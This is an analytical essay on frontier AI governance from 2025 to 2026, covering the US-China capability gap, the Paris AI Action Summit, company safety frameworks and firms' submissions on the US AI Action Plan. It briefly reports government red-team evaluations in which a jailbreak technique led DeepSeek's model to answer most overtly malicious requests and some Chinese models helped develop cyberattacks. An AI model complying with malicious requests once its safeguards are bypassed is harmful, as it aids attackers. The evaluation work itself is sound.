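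In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of designing web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the lead gone, but American models were still ahead, at least in cybersecurity. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. Still, it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which few models had done.

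By late November the gap was six to seven months on Epoch AI's figures, and Tom's Hardware said it might grow to nine. China Daily, the Chinese state newspaper that published *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), had put the gap at about 3% in October. Both figures can be true, because the newspaper was comparing performance at one moment, and a small difference in scores can take months to close. Over two years, the US lead could fairly be called narrow, but the measurements don't show it steadily disappearing.

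### What rules would cost

How much a rule shortens the lead depends on the kind of rule. Suppose the lead is seven months and a law requires two months of testing before each release. If the company keeps working on its next model during testing, Chinese models would trail released American ones by five months instead of seven, and the gap would stay at five months. A law that slowed development itself by a quarter would shorten the lead by three months every year and eliminate it in 28 months.

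Both calculations assume that Chinese companies would carry on at the same speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this, because Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models, a method known as distillation, and copy techniques that American companies have already proved. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would also lose about six months of material to learn from. The article concludes that the United States could regulate without an agreement with China.

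The best reply is that nobody knows how well Chinese companies would do without American help. They have strong researchers, and they would have every reason to develop their own methods if they could no longer get them from the United States. They could also get an American model through a leak or theft while its developer was still testing it. And if AI soon does much of the work of building better AI, as Amodei expects, a gap of a few months then could become permanent. The companies that worry most about China have a stronger case against limits on development than against tests before release.

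OpenAI's historical example gives this argument little support. In the Blueprint, Lehane blamed Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of a vehicle with a flag, for stunting the country's car industry. But Parliament passed the law for steam engines, about twenty years before Karl Benz built his petrol car in Germany, and removed the main restrictions in 1896, long before mass production. The example shows that a bad rule can outlive its purpose, which is a reason to review rules regularly.

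Leading in AI may also not bring decisive power. Much of AI's effect on a country's strength depends on how widely people use it, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot let anyone download their leading models. Axios pointed out that the United States can stay ahead and still fail to stop other countries from choosing cheaper Chinese models. A company that believes AI will improve itself could answer that the first country to reach that point might never lose its advantage. If AI won't improve itself, a seven-month lead is still valuable, but it is hard to see why losing a month or two of it would decide which country dominates the century.

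### Whether rivals can agree

The argument that rules would help China would fail if Chinese companies followed the same rules. Rival powers have made such agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s, and in 1987 they agreed to scrap a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

The test ban talks of 1963 show how disputes over inspections can hold up such agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to end nuclear tests, but the Americans wanted at least seven visits a year to Soviet territory to check for underground tests, and the Soviets offered two or three. So they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside, and went on testing underground. China condemned the treaty and tested its first bomb the next year. It didn't join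 the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

AI is a hard case for the same reason. A government can run a model in secret, and a finished model leaves no fallout. Governments have also cheated where checks were weak. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. In 2015 China promised the United States not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and by 2018 American officials were accusing it of breaking the promise. These cases are good reasons to reject an agreement that nobody can check, but they don't show that a checkable one would fail.

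### What China proposed in 2025

China publicly supported international governance of AI. It signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and his government suggested Shanghai as the headquarters. The government also published a plan for global AI governance that supported the role of the United Nations, common standards and wider access to AI in poorer countries.

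But China's proposal included no capability threshold, no binding duties on developers and no power to enter laboratories. It was closer to the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues described in 2023, which would spread access to AI, than to a body that monitors safety. Wider access would also suit China, which struggles to buy advanced chips. An American company could reasonably say that China had offered cooperation on its own terms and left out the difficult commitments. The same criticism applies to the US-led coalition in OpenAI's Blueprint, which also had no inspectors.

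Chinese companies also face rules at home. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register services that could influence public opinion and put them through a security assessment. American companies faced no federal equivalent in 2025. DeepSeek was able to release R1 even though Chinese law was stricter in that respect.

But much of the Chinese regime concerns political content, and it has not produced strong protection against dangerous uses. When CAISI's testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST. In 2026, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 refused to help develop cyberattacks in the institutes' tests, though GLM-5.2 did refuse most openly malicious requests. So Chinese companies do obey rules,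 but different ones from those a frontier safety law would impose on American companies.

It is unknown whether China would accept stronger international agreements, because neither the US nor China proposed an inspection agreement in 2025. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI, but a few weeks later El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) still found neither willing to slow down.

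If the United States and China did negotiate, they would probably have to start with the largest training runs. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested tracking the compute and energy that such runs use. Chip smuggling would make even this tracking unreliable, and inspectors would find it harder still to track what a company does with a finished model.

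## The Paris summit of February 2025 and the companies' reactions

Governments and AI companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. It was the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish their safety frameworks by then. Because both the United States and China attended, it was also an obvious occasion to ask for the next stage of international oversight. Anthropic came closest to doing so, but it wanted action from national governments rather than an international body.

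### How the agenda changed

France had moved the summit away from catastrophic risk well before Donald Trump won the US election. Pouget wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (July 2024) that the hosts had already given dangerous frontier models a lower priority so they could promote openness and innovation. France had commercial reasons to prefer this agenda. It is home to Mistral AI, one of the few European companies that build large general-purpose models, and in late 2023 it had tried to soften the EU AI Act's rules for such models.

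The Paris summit also drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. They discussed investment, culture, the environment and access to AI in poorer countries. This wider agenda made sense because most countries have no frontier company, and jobs and energy prices may matter more to them than testing models for bioweapons risks. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats but still called the summit a missed opportunity.

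Some preparatory work did deal with governance. A working group of 29 countries, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups met for seven months before the summit. Its chairs, Singh and Verdier, explained in their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group set out to map the fields where AI needs governance, including safety frameworks, and to find points of consensus. Such a map could help governments decide who should inspect what, but it did not make anyone responsible for inspections.

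Researchers who worried about catastrophic risk mostly met at the summit's side events, which numbered about 100. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, had just led the first International AI Safety Report, which covered catastrophic misuse and loss of control. CSIS found that these risks had almost disappeared from the official documents, and that leaders played them down in their speeches.

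President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to attract investment to France and announced commitments of more than €109 billion. GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* described a country more interested in investment than in leading Europe on regulation. Macron told reporters that having no rules would be dangerous but that Europe might also give itself too many, as quoted in OpenUK's *Academics and industry leaders Paris AI summit wishlists* (2025). In his closing speech he promised to cut red tape but argued for regulation, DW reported.

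### The declaration and the two refusals

In the summit's final declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, the signatories promised to widen access to AI, make it sustainable and cooperate on its governance. Their concrete plans were a platform for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs, and more work on its environmental impact. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. But the declaration contained no warning of catastrophic harm like Bletchley's and imposed no duties on developers.

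Counts of the signatories range from 57 to just over 60, probably because some countries joined late and some counts leave out blocs such as the European Union. China signed, but the signatories took on almost no obligations, so this is poor evidence that China would accept inspectors.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration, apparently for opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions of national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The US government declined to explain its decision, Law Gazette noted, but it reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity, inclusivity and the environment.

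Some people doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, found it hard to say what in the text the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because British companies could keep working closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington. Its stated reason fits the government's decision three days later to put "Security" in the name of its safety institute. But refusing to sign did nothing to strengthen the text, and it left Britain and the United States, which had set up the first safety institutes, outside the largest agreement of the summit series.

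### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February, in his first foreign address. He opened by telling delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He then promised to keep American AI the world's "gold standard", avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias and protect workers.

"The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," Vance said, but by building power plants and chip factories. Near the end he added that not all concerns about safety would "go out the window," but that "focus matters." He named no dangerous capability that governments should test for. The security risks he discussed were authoritarian countries stealing AI or using it for surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to protect American models and chips from those countries.

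Vance was much more specific about foreign regulation. He objected to governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and said that "America cannot and will not accept that". He criticised two European laws by name: the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data. Neither is mainly about AI. He still said the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that help AI develop instead of strangling it. These could include shared standards, but hardly an inspector with powers to restrict deployment.

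Vance also gave the companies a reason to be careful about asking for rules. He said the loudest calls for regulation often come from businesses that already dominate a market, and that when a "massive incumbent" requests safety regulation, politicians should ask who benefits.

The question is fair because the cost of complying with a rule often doesn't depend on a company's size. A $5 million audit would take 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $5 billion a year, but half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. The usual solution is a threshold like the one in Altman's 2023 requests, but Vance did not discuss thresholds. His test is just as useful when a large company asks for fewer rules, because an incumbent that wants relief from state laws has as much to gain as one that wants licences.

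### What the companies said

On the day Vance spoke, Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement from Dario Amodei. It asked the next summit to concentrate on keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian countries, partly by controlling the supply of chips, and on the security risks and economic effects of advanced AI. Amodei expected AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He said it could bring the largest change to the labour market in history. Vance had just told the summit that industry leaders who worry about replacing workers "really miss the point".

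On security, Amodei asked for two things from governments:

- they should enforce transparency about companies' safety plans;
- they should help measure the risks of cyberattacks, autonomous AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including through outside evaluators, "for developers building in their countries".

Each government would therefore oversee the developers on its own territory. Unlike the Seoul commitments, this would bind companies to be open about their plans, but Amodei did not propose licences, a power to block releases or international inspectors. He also put competition with authoritarian countries first on his list. In Paris, Anthropic and OpenAI differed mainly over how much governments should demand at home.

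Amodei wanted the next summit to take up his three subjects. When it met in New Delhi in February 2026, it was Altman who told delegates that the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026).

OpenAI emphasised growth in Paris. Four days before Vance's speech, OpenAI (2025) said it looked forward to discussing how AI could drive economic growth, promised an economic blueprint for Europe, and named French customers such as the drug company Sanofi. It then reported progress on its safety work, including agreements with the US and UK safety institutes, which had tested its o1-preview and o1 models. OpenAI promised to keep fulfilling its voluntary commitments but did not ask for new oversight.

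The next day, Altman published an op-ed in Le Monde. "If we want growth, jobs and progress, we must allow innovators to innovate," he wrote, in OpenUK's English version. He told European regulators to consider the downsides of their decisions while other countries moved ahead. According to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of Paris AI Summit... Sam Altman Criticizes European AI Regulations*, he also praised France's investment in research, computing infrastructure and nuclear power, but doubted that the EU would follow its example.

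After Vance had spoken, Altman told the summit that the vice president had "said a lot of things that I really liked", Fox News (2025) reported. He singled out the scale of the economic opportunity, so his praise doesn't show that he agreed with everything Vance said about safety or foreign laws. Elsewhere in Paris that day, OpenAI staff told reporters that the company wanted to supply governments with "democratic AI" as an alternative to "autocratic AI" (Hersey, 2025, *OpenAI pivots to provider of 'democratic AI' in face of 'autocratic AI'*). Chris Lehane, who was also in Paris, told Axios (2025) a month later that it was time to speed up AI policy for the Trump era.

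Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still wanted international rules, while Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the summit that the biggest risk with AI could be missing out on it. The two views are compatible, but a government persuaded by Pichai would have felt little urgency to write rules.

Microsoft and Meta had set out their views on regulation before the summit. On 3 January, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the United States should not slow its private sector with heavy-handed regulation. Four days later, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would work with Trump to push back against governments that were "going after American companies". On 4 February, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign the EU's planned code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. He called its requirements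 unworkable. Vance made a similar complaint about European regulation a week later.

### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

Most frontier companies published a framework in time for the Paris summit, but several did so only in the last few days before it. The six main companies' positions were as follows.

| Company | Framework | First published | Position at the summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | In force, revised in October 2024 |
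| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | In force; OpenAI promised a revision for later in 2025 and published it in April |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Revised on 4 February 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | New |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | New |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 10 February 2025 | Draft only; final version in August 2025 |

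Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there had more influence on the other companies' documents. xAI's draft covered only models that it was not yet developing, so it placed no limits on the Grok models of the time. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, and missed that deadline too. Among the other signatories, China's Zhipu AI and Mistral AI, which is based in Paris, had apparently published nothing.

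The published frameworks also gave companies wide discretion. Meta, for example, promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level of risk, but a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list, such as a major cyberattack or the spread of biological weapons. If Meta judged that criminals could cause the same catastrophe with a rival's model, its own model might never count as critical. Each company could reason this way about the others. An outside overseer with access to several companies' models could prevent this by applying the same test to all of them.

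Paris would have been a good place to compare the frameworks. But according to CSIS, none of the companies presented theirs, and they used the summit to talk about innovation and show new products. Governments didn't ask them to account for their promises in the declaration, either.

Most of the big announcements were about money. Besides the French total, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced €50 billion for AI on top of €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged. France, Google, Salesforce and several foundations backed Current AI, a new foundation that had an initial $400 million for open datasets and other public-interest AI projects and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Google and OpenAI also supported ROOST, a project to build free online safety tools, with child protection as its first concern. These projects may do a lot of good,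 but none of them involves testing what frontier models can do before release.

### Who moved first

The companies had taken their main positions before Vance spoke in Paris, so his speech cannot explain them. Altman's Washington Post op-ed appeared more than six months before the speech, and OpenAI's Economic Blueprint appeared four weeks before it. Smith, Zuckerberg and Kaplan had also stated their views by then. On 4 February, Hassabis and his Google colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, in a post explaining why Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

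The speech can't explain the declaration's weakness on safety either. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the text that EU officials circulated to member governments, is dated 7 February, before the speech. The weakness came from the French agenda and the difficulty of getting dozens of countries to agree. Companies adjusted to that agenda too. OpenAI welcomed the summit's "wider focus on opportunities and innovation" on the day the text was circulated.

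Vance's speech mattered more after the summit. OpenAI and Google both cited it approvingly in their March comments to the White House. This shows that they found the speech useful in lobbying the administration, not that it had persuaded them of anything new.

Trump's election is harder to dismiss than the speech as an explanation for the companies' shift. Smith, Zuckerberg and Kaplan all spoke after the election, and each had good reasons to please the incoming or new administration. Altman's op-ed appeared while Joe Biden was president, but the Republican platform already promised to repeal Biden's AI order, so Altman could have been preparing for either election result. However, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 the following month, when the White House still supported safety testing. Anthropic also faced the new administration in February, yet it publicly criticised the summit, so a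 company could still ask for more government oversight without waiting for US policy to change.

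## What the companies told the White House about the AI Action Plan

The White House opened comments on its AI Action Plan on 6 February 2025, and the companies responded a few weeks after the Paris summit. Anthropic submitted its comments on 6 March, OpenAI and Google on 13 March, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on 14 March.

Early reports put the number of comments at 8,755. The official collection, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* (2025), has 10,068, even after NITRD, the federal office that gathered them, removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions. The government released the comments on 24 April, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan* (2025). Until then, outsiders saw only what the companies chose to share. IFP (2025), a Washington think tank, later built a searchable database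 of the recommendations.

OpenAI and Google both included a line letting the government reuse their text in the Plan without attribution. That makes it hard to show which ideas came from whom.

### OpenAI's exchange

OpenAI (2025) expanded on a trade from its Economic Blueprint, with access to its models on one side and relief from state laws on the other. It would work roughly like this:

1. A company, whether a start-up or a large firm, decides whether to take part.
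2. The company deals with a single federal "front door" in the Department of Commerce, perhaps a redesigned version of the US AI Safety Institute, which brings in experts from other agencies.
3. The government learns about the company's most advanced models and their risks, partly through tests on secure federal premises.
4. In return, the government shares classified intelligence about threats, protects the information it receives and makes it easier for the company to win federal contracts.
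5. The company also gets protection from liability, including an exemption from state rules that "focus on frontier model security".

OpenAI justified the exemption by citing the "781 and counting" AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. That figure includes proposals on every kind of AI question, and most bills don't become law. An exemption for frontier model security would not affect the great majority of them. The only example OpenAI named, California's SB 1047, never became law because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Altman himself had asked the Senate for outside audits in 2023.

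The exemption OpenAI requested is hard to reconcile with its leaders' 2023 plan, which exempted only weaker models from licences and audits. State laws on frontier model security deal with the strongest models, so OpenAI was asking for relief from rules on the only models its leaders had argued should be overseen.

OpenAI could answer in two ways. It could say that no model had yet reached the capability threshold its leaders had in mind, which is difficult to dispute because they never specified it. It could also say that fifty states are the wrong bodies to regulate a technology with national security risks. This is a good argument for a federal law with similar duties, but OpenAI didn't ask for one. It asked Congress to remove the state rules and offered a voluntary programme as the replacement.

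If federal testers found that an unreleased model gave real help to someone building a biological weapon, OpenAI's proposal would let them warn the company and share intelligence that might help it fix the problem. They couldn't delay the release, and the company could leave the programme at any time.

OpenAI didn't explain whether a company that left the voluntary programme would lose its exemption from state laws. If it did, a company that refused tests would face those laws again, which would give it some reason to cooperate. If it kept the exemption, it would have neither state nor federal duties. Ending the exemption on departure seems a defensible bargain, although the states would still have to trust federal testers who can't block anything.

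OpenAI's letter also lists democratic principles, including that developers follow technical standards and face consequences when they don't. But OpenAI wanted protection from liability, which is the usual way to impose such consequences.

### Three tiers of customers for American AI

OpenAI's more ambitious proposals about other countries concerned sales. In January 2025, the Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced chips. A small group of close allies could buy freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and most countries faced caps on their purchases. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers and move most countries up.

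- **Tier I** would take in allies and any other country that commits to "democratic AI principles" and is unlikely to let American chips leak elsewhere. The caps would go.
- **Tier II** would cover only countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach Tier III. They would face stricter security requirements and have a clear route to Tier I.
- **Tier III** would consist of China and a few countries aligned with it, without access to American AI systems.

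OpenAI explained the scheme in marketing terms. The "total addressable market" was the whole world except China and its few allies, and the aim was to get as many countries in that market as possible to build on American technology.

OpenAI's proposal would also set international rules, in a way. To get American chips, a country might have to ban Chinese equipment from the data centres that use them, keep its distance from the Chinese military and coordinate its cybersecurity with other Tier I governments. None of these conditions involves testing a model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also asked Washington to "coordinate global bans" on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips. In 2023, Altman told senators that the US could use its power over the chip supply chain to bring other countries into shared safety standards, but in 2025 OpenAI proposed using that power to gain market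 share and protect against theft.

OpenAI also asked the government to prevent "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American AI companies. The request appears in the copyright chapter, where OpenAI complained about EU rules that let rights holders keep their work out of training data and about similar plans in Britain. It was therefore not aimed mainly at foreign safety laws, though the phrase "legal regimes" is broad enough to include them. In the export chapter, OpenAI wanted American diplomats to encourage "pro-growth safety and security policies" abroad.

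### Google's objections to state laws and disclosure

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) also supported federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. Unlike OpenAI, Google didn't present preemption as part of a trade. It called preemption "properly a federal prerogative" and wanted a single national framework that would protect national security and let companies innovate.

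Google wanted the government to be able to test frontier models, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where federal agencies know things that companies don't. It suggested that the Commerce Department create voluntary evaluations and help build a private testing industry. But it argued that governments should generally avoid "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. The licences that Altman requested in 2023 would have been such checkpoints.

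Google opposed any legal disclosure requirement that would expose trade secrets, help competitors copy a product or show attackers how to get around a model's protections. These are real risks, particularly the last, since a public report on how testers broke a model's safeguards could help attackers. A government could deal with much of this by asking for sensitive details in confidence, but Google didn't take up that option.

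Google preferred model cards and technical reports, in which a developer describes a model, its tests and its limits, and called them "already an industry norm". Twelve days later it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It published one about three weeks after the release, when many people were already using the model. The main argument for making at least part of this norm a legal duty is that companies are free to break a norm whenever a launch is urgent.

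### Home-government testing

Google's most original proposal was for the United States to promote an international norm of "home government" testing, in which a developer works with its own government on narrow scientific tests and other governments accept the result. Google summed this up as "test once, run everywhere".

Suppose Britain passed a law that required a test before any powerful model went on sale there. (It had no such law in 2025.) An American model would enter the British market as follows:

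1. The US and British governments agree which capabilities matter, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how much help is too much.
2. The developer gives its unreleased model to testers at the US Department of Commerce, who run the tests.
3. The developer shows the British regulator that it has worked with its home government, and the Americans share their assessment.
4. Britain accepts the assessment instead of running its own, and the model goes on sale.

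Likewise, a British developer would undergo tests in Britain and sell in the United States. This would be a light form of international oversight, because each government would rely on another's checks.

The proposal has advantages. If 20 countries each tested a model for two weeks, one after another, testing would take 40 weeks. They could all test at once, but then 20 teams would have access to an unreleased model, and each additional team would make theft more likely. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons experts who could judge whether a model's answers are dangerous, so one good test by a government that does may be more useful than 20 poor ones.

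The scheme would fail first where the home tester is weak. If American testers would notice a dangerous capability 60% of the time and British testers 80% of the time, the Americans alone would miss it 40% of the time. If both tested and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it only 8% of the time (0.4 × 0.2). Their mistakes would probably overlap, because testers share methods. But even if the British found everything the Americans found, the two together would miss it only 20% of the time, half as often as the Americans alone.

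The result changes if the figures are swapped, so that the Americans find the capability 80% of the time and the British 60%. If the British find nothing that the Americans miss, a second test adds only delay. So Google's proposal works well when the strongest testers are in the developers' own country. The United States has a good claim to having the strongest testers for nuclear weapons. Its claim is less obvious for general testing of AI models, because Britain set up its institute early and funded it generously.

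Another problem is that Google's submission would require a developer to "demonstrate collaboration" with its home government but doesn't specify that the model has to pass the government's tests. A company could hand over a model, receive a worrying report, release the model anyway and still meet that requirement. Google also wanted shared risk thresholds, so it may have expected countries to agree on a pass mark. Without one, Britain would be accepting proof only that a test had taken place.

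Home governments also have reasons to be lenient. They gain taxes, jobs and influence when their companies sell abroad, while part of the harm from a bad model falls on other countries. Aviation, which Ho and colleagues used as a model for AI in 2023, shows the risk. Regulators around the world largely relied on American approval of Boeing's 737 MAX, and the US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's staff. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did, and the European regulator insisted on its own review and test flights before letting it fly again.

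The conflict of interest would be worse between rival countries. If Britain accepted China's assessment of a DeepSeek model, it would be trusting Beijing to judge a Chinese company that Beijing wants to succeed. If Britain refused, China would have little reason to accept American assessments. Google avoided this problem by limiting the idea to "aligned countries", but that excludes the models that most worry American officials. It would also do little about downloadable models, which people can get from a foreign website whatever their own government decides.

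Even allies may certify their own companies too easily. France lobbied over the EU AI Act, so a French tester would very likely feel pressure over a Mistral model. Sometimes it isn't clear which government is the home government. Google DeepMind is based in London and its parent company is in California, so Google might be able to choose between British and American testers for the same model.

A body modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization could check national testers by giving them all the same sample models and comparing their findings. Importing countries could also keep the right to run spot checks. Google proposed neither, and it wanted market access "without the need for additional government evaluations". I think relying on the home government's tests could be a sensible part of an international system, but only if someone outside that government can find out when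 the tests are bad.

Google's norm would affect the EU more immediately than Britain. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the most capable general-purpose models itself, and the norm would discourage the Commission from using that power on American models.

### Anthropic's case for testing at home

Anthropic (2025) asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the institute's agreements with companies. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that housed the institute, to work with the intelligence and defence agencies to develop tests for national security risks. The testers would need classified computing facilities and staff who understood both AI and weapons.

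This resembles what OpenAI and Google wanted, but Anthropic also allowed for compulsory tests. It wrote that if there were evidence that AI systems posed "critical national security risks", the government should require developers "like Anthropic" to test for them. It didn't ask for preemption of state laws.

Anthropic gave two pieces of evidence that this point might be near. Its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development, which the US and UK institutes had helped to confirm. DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious intent was clear. Anthropic worried that a later, more capable model might be just as willing to answer, though it didn't think R1's knowledge was dangerous in itself.

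The weakness of the request is its trigger for compulsory testing. Anthropic didn't define critical risk or say who would decide whether the evidence was sufficient. The evidence would also have to come largely from voluntary tests, so a company could delay compulsory testing by keeping its models away from the testers. Anthropic's answer was to build the government's ability to test first, which is reasonable, since a legal duty is of little use if nobody can carry out the test. It also asked the administration to encourage companies towards a "common standard of information disclosure", whereas Google mostly warned against excessive disclosure.

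Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls in some detail:

- The government should restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for sale to China. It was weaker than Nvidia's best chips for the initial training of a model, but very good at generating text, which newer training methods require in large amounts.
- Countries with a high risk of smuggling should have to sign an agreement with the United States before they host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. They would align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling to China and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
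- The government should lower the limit below which buyers in the middle tier of countries needed no licence. The limit was 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, should get more money.

The limit on licence-free orders shows why Anthropic worried about smuggling. Thirty front companies ordering 1,699 chips each could collect 50,970 without any review, more than the number that would otherwise require an agreement between governments.

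Those agreements are the only binding international commitments in Anthropic's submission. They would cover the chips that enter a country but leave oversight of the models trained on them to each government.

### Microsoft, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum

Microsoft's submission was mostly about the conditions for growth. According to PYMNTS, the company planned to invest more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025 and wanted a modern electricity grid, easier permits for data centres, more government data for training AI and a national effort to teach people about AI. Its safety and security requests included laws against deepfake fraud and more use of AI in defence and cybersecurity.

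Meta focused on protecting open models, which anyone can download. It warned that restrictions would leave the field to authoritarian countries, and that differing state laws would raise costs. It also asked Trump for an executive order confirming that training on public data is fair use under copyright law. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta's argument that export controls on open models would let companies like DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds". Platformer pointed out that Meta didn't mention researchers' use of its Llama models to build applications for the Chinese military.

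Meta's concern is consistent with its position in 2023, when it didn't join the calls for licensing.

The Frontier Model Forum's members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. Its *FMF Response* (2025) asked for more research on how to measure AI risks, continued federal testing for national security dangers, and programmes for voluntary evaluations before and after release.

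It was also more positive about foreign testers than its largest members were in their own submissions. It wanted the government to work more closely with the UK AI Security Institute and similar bodies, and called this "essential" for deploying American models securely abroad and for international trust. An industry body tends to publish only what none of its members strongly opposes, so this is decent evidence that all six found cooperation between national testers acceptable, though it doesn't show how much any of them would have done to get it.

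### Requests for an international inspector

The request for comments listed international collaboration among its topics, but none of the four submissions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Forum proposes an international inspector. Full-text searches for "inspector", "IAEA" and "United Nations" find nothing in any of them. OpenAI's letter mentions artificial general intelligence several times but never superintelligence, the subject of its 2023 plan. The published accounts of Microsoft's and Meta's submissions don't mention an inspector either, but they are short and could easily have left out such a proposal.

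The requests from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Forum compare as follows.

| Submission | State AI laws | Testing by the US government | Other countries | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exempt participating companies from rules on frontier model security | Voluntary, through one federal office | Three tiers of access to American AI; bans on Huawei chips | No caps for Tier I; strict controls on China |
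| Google | Preempt laws that affect frontier models | Voluntary evaluations of major risks | Shared standards and home-government testing; pressure on restrictive foreign rules | Fewer burdens on American cloud companies |
| Anthropic | No request | Keep the safety institute; require tests if there is evidence of critical risk | Agreements against chip smuggling | Restrict the H20; lower the licence-free limit |
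| Frontier Model Forum | No request | Voluntary, before and after release | Closer work with UK AISI and similar bodies | No request |

A company that still favoured an international inspector had little to gain by raising the idea with an administration whose stated aim was American dominance. Silence in March 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what its leaders believed, though better evidence of what they were willing to lobby for. Other groups did ask for stronger oversight, at least within the United States. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, wanted full funding for the safety institute and federal oversight of safety protocols for advanced AI.

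### What the Action Plan adopted

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, a day after Trump's 180-day deadline. It has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and recommends more than 90 actions to federal agencies. IAPP's *AI in every home* explains that the Plan doesn't bind the agencies, but three accompanying executive orders do. Those orders dealt with "woke" AI in government, permits for data centres and exports of American AI, but not with testing models for dangerous capabilities.

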